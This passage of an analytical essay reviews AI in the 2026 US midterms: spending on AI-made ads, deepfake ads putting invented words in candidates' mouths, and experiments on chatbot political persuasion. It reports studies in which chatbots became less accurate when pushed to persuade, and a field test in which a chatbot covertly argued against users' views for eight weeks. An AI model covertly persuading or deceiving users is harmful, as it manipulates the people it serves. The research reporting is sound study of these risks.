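A later count put the figure at $187m (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Some of the growth must reflect better searching. In May the group relied mainly on news reports and on-screen disclaimers, because its staff had only just started checking ads for AI themselves. But a change of method alone could not plausibly explain a rise from $50,000 to $137m.

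These sums are almost entirely the cost of placing the ads, not of making them with AI. The researchers identified each ad and then took AdImpact's estimate of the spending behind it on television, streaming and online. The average of about $620,000 per ad is the cost of reaching a large audience. The totals therefore show that campaigns trusted AI-made ads enough to spend heavily on running them. This spending was still a small part of the market, since even $187m is under 2% of the $12bn that advertisers spent.

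There is less evidence on production cost. Republicans told Axios that AI-made ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, and that polling simulated voters is much cheaper than polling real ones (Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*). They are probably right about the ads, which need no camera crew or location. The simulated polls are good value only if they are accurate. Both claims are the users' own impressions, with no invoices to support them.

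The partisan gap is much wider in ads than in other uses of AI. In AAPC's 2026 survey, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily. In the candidates' material from 2023 to 2025, Republicans had only about 5% more AI content than Democrats. But Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending on AI-made ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by October. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg (2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*) that Republicans view the technology more favourably and that their voters are less likely to object. Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini.

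The ads ranged from a stock shot of a handshake to invented footage of an opponent. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech on God and gender that he never gave. A conservative nonprofit's ad put Talarico in a dress and had him sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". People viewed that ad millions of times, according to Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026). Other ads placed Democrats beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

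The count may overrepresent such ads. Michael Franz, another co-director, said in May that his team catches the obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. The team would probably miss an ad with an AI-made sunset behind a real candidate.

The Economist had treated cheap content and faked footage as separate subjects. In 2026 campaigns combined them in ordinary ads that they paid for and put their names to. Before AI, an ad-maker who wanted Talarico in a musical would have needed a lookalike, a costume and a studio. One Republican consultant told AAPC that AI dramatisations are "ethically no different than actors". That comparison is easier to accept for the song than for an ad that Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released in November 2025. It showed Senator Jon Ossoff backing a government shutdown and saying that he had seen a farm only on Instagram,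 which he had never said. Ossoff's campaign called it deception, and Collins replied, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

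## Are voters as hard to persuade as the article assumed?

The Economist expected fakes to matter little because research suggested that campaign messages of any kind rarely change how people vote. That research has held up well for ads, and heavy spending on AI-made ads in 2026 doesn't show that they won votes. But since 2025 researchers have shown in large experiments that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions considerably. It is much less clear that this matters in elections, because the researchers paid people to have those conversations and few voters seek them out.

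### Why political scientists expect small effects

The best-known evidence for the minimal-effects hypothesis comes from the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. They combined 40 field experiments on contact and advertising by American campaigns and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero, as Simon and Altay recount in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025).

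Party loyalty explains much of this. Many voters form it early in life and judge new claims through it. By the autumn of an election year, they have also heard plenty from both sides. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

Repeating ads doesn't seem to help much. Simon and Altay describe a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. They also cite a 2025 report by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. This made no measurable difference to turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. We can't infer from this what would happen if nobody saw any ads, because the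 participants still lived through the rest of the campaign.

The Economist relied on other studies and described one of them wrongly. It said that Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had studied Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign and estimated that the campaign moved vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. Their paper is about false news stories in general, and the estimate is hypothetical, based on the assumption that one false story persuades as well as one television ad. It therefore can't be used to judge whether fakes persuade better than ads, which is what we would want to know about deepfakes.

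The article describes the other studies broadly correctly, but they support its forecast only indirectly. The 2023 study of Russian Twitter accounts found little or no link between seeing their tweets and changing one's views. Users were not randomly assigned to see the tweets, however, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. The Economist also called the accounts "bots", though people ran many of them. In Meta's 2020 experiments, researchers did assign users at random, but they changed the mix and order of posts in users' feeds rather than trying to persuade them.

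### Do the same limits explain 2024?

Simon and Altay argue that these limits explain why AI did not upend the 2024 elections. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they see distribution, not production, as the main obstacle for AI misinformation. Voters have little attention to spare and get most of their political news from a few familiar sources. A fake that reaches them still has to change their minds.

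This is a good explanation of why fakes had so little visible effect, and Simon and Altay did not invent it afterwards, since they were already sceptical before the elections. But it is less informative about chatbots, because elections in which hardly anyone consulted one are weak evidence of how well they persuade. In a 2024 survey of eight countries that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics.

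### What happens when people talk to a chatbot

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. In the first, published in Nature, researchers assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That doesn't mean 3.9% of them switched sides, since a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on such a scale will still vote for Trump.

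The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland and found larger shifts there than in the polarised United States, a difference the political scientist Lisa Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. This fits the minimal-effects research, from which we would expect the smallest shifts where party loyalties are strongest.

The second study, in Science, was much bigger and concerned policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants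 again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

Sam Altman worried in 2023 about "personalized 1:1 persuasion". In these experiments, the one-to-one format mattered a lot, but personalising the conversation by giving the chatbot information about the person added less than half a point on average. Telling the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

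Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the Nature study, chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

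Newer models seem to persuade better than real campaign ads. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots and ads about equally persuasive in experiments run around the turn of 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were ahead by August 2025. On letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video ad raised it by 13.5. But the chatbots had more time to make their case. They typically wrote about 600 words, while the ad lasted a minute at most.

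*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which AI beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. AI also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, according to Import AI (2026). Both findings are about text, and canvassers may do better in person.

The most interesting result for campaigns may be that chatbots can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the instructions that changed the most minds did not produce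 the most signatures.

The minimal-effects hypothesis is about changing people's votes, so it doesn't rule this out. A campaign can gain from a chatbot that gets its own supporters to donate or turn out, even if the chatbot never converts an opponent. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes much less effort than voting, so the 19.7 points may not carry over to turnout.

### What does a persuaded voter cost?

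An essay in MIT Technology Review in December 2025 estimated that chatbot exchanges with all 174 million registered American voters would cost less than $1 million. That is about half a cent per voter, but it covers only the computing, not the work of getting voters to talk to a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to talk with a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, lowered it to $2.39. At these prices, talking to every registered voter would cost between $416 million and $640 million, even if they all agreed. But of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message.

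Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter through conversation costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 through YouTube ads. They assumed that each conversation raised support for a policy by a lasting 5 percentage points. The estimate is for changing voters' minds about a policy, which is easier than changing their vote.

The comparison also depends heavily on an assumption that favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that ads would have only 1% as much effect in real life as in a survey, while chatbots would keep their full effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about ads. The median answer was 14%, which would make ads cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots. Choosing 1% is defensible given Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero, but then it is hard to see why chatbots should lose none of their effect. I don't think these numbers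 show that either method is cheaper.

Small campaigns can also run out of people to persuade. If a candidate showed the $1 offer to all 50,000 voters in a state legislative district, and they responded as Chen and colleagues' audience did, about 440 would have a real conversation. If those conversations raised support by 5 points, the candidate would gain about 22 supporters. That could decide a very close race, but most candidates could probably find 22 votes in other ways.

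### Why the effect may not reach the ballot box

Attention explains some of the gap between experiments and elections, because people who have agreed to discuss politics for money will read several hundred words of argument that a voter could simply close. The experiments also don't include an opponent. If both campaigns ran equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect might cancel out, as may already happen with ads. And most of the effect fades within a month, so a campaign would need to reach people late in the race, when they are most likely to ignore politics. Jacky Chang, who was chief technology officer of Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, told The Economist that most voters treat all political messages as spam.

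The best test of the gap so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It used a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters turned to for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

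The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect corresponds to 21 percentage points and that of quiet persuasion to 1 point. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as the effects in the Science study did, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the effect of quiet persuasion.

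Quiet persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But even those who did see the arguments changed their views little, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also noticed the persuasion, rating the chatbot as more biased than the control group did. They were less willing to keep using it, which would give a company some reason not to try this.

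Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot's owner might do in secret, but a campaign would usually have to attract people to its own chatbot. The Economist described an early attempt in which a group friendly to Francis Suarez, a Republican presidential candidate, built a talking avatar of him to answer voters' questions. The Economist called the avatar "underwhelming", and Suarez left the race in August 2023.

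Voters might instead raise politics with the chatbots they already use. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. These shares are small, but people have many conversations. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms. At ten conversations a week, the minimum that participants were paid for, that is roughly one midterm conversation for every two people over eight weeks. Interest may also grow, since Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that people seek more political information from Claude as elections approach. But they mostly want facts, and answering factual questions fairly is not campaigning.

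### Has AI made voters more mistrustful?

The Economist wrote that AI would "presumably" leave voters "more mistrustful, cynical and intransigent". The chatbot experiments are evidence against voters becoming more intransigent, since participants became more open to the other side's position, at least for a while. There is plenty of evidence that people dislike AI in politics, but disliking it is different from losing trust.

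In survey experiments with more than 7,600 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues found that people generally disapproved of AI in campaigns, especially when it was used to deceive. Yet parties that used AI deceptively did not become significantly less popular with either their supporters or their opponents. Respondents who read about deceptive uses did become more supportive of regulating AI. If voters react this way in real elections, campaigns have little reason to give up deceptive ads.

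People may judge a campaign more harshly when its chatbot contacts them directly. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in America and Britain to imagine discussing an issue they cared about with either a human campaigner or a chatbot. The researchers examined whether people penalised campaigns for using AI and for openly trying to persuade. Such reactions could make campaign chatbots less useful, but we can't learn from imagined conversations whether AI has lowered trust in elections.

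Polls can't settle that either. In the eight-country survey from 2024, 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content, but someone can worry about fakes and still trust the vote count. The Economist also pointed out that Americans' trust in institutions was falling before Facebook existed.

The basic-income experiment comes closest to a direct test. Velez and colleagues found no measurable fall in trust in the chatbot, even though users sensed its bias. But they measured trust in a product, and the experiment lasted only weeks.

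The Economist could still turn out to be right. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Constant warnings about deepfakes could deepen that scepticism. Simon, who had thought fears of AI swinging elections overblown, takes this risk more seriously, and in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* he warns of a steady erosion of trust in institutions. For now the worry is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it.
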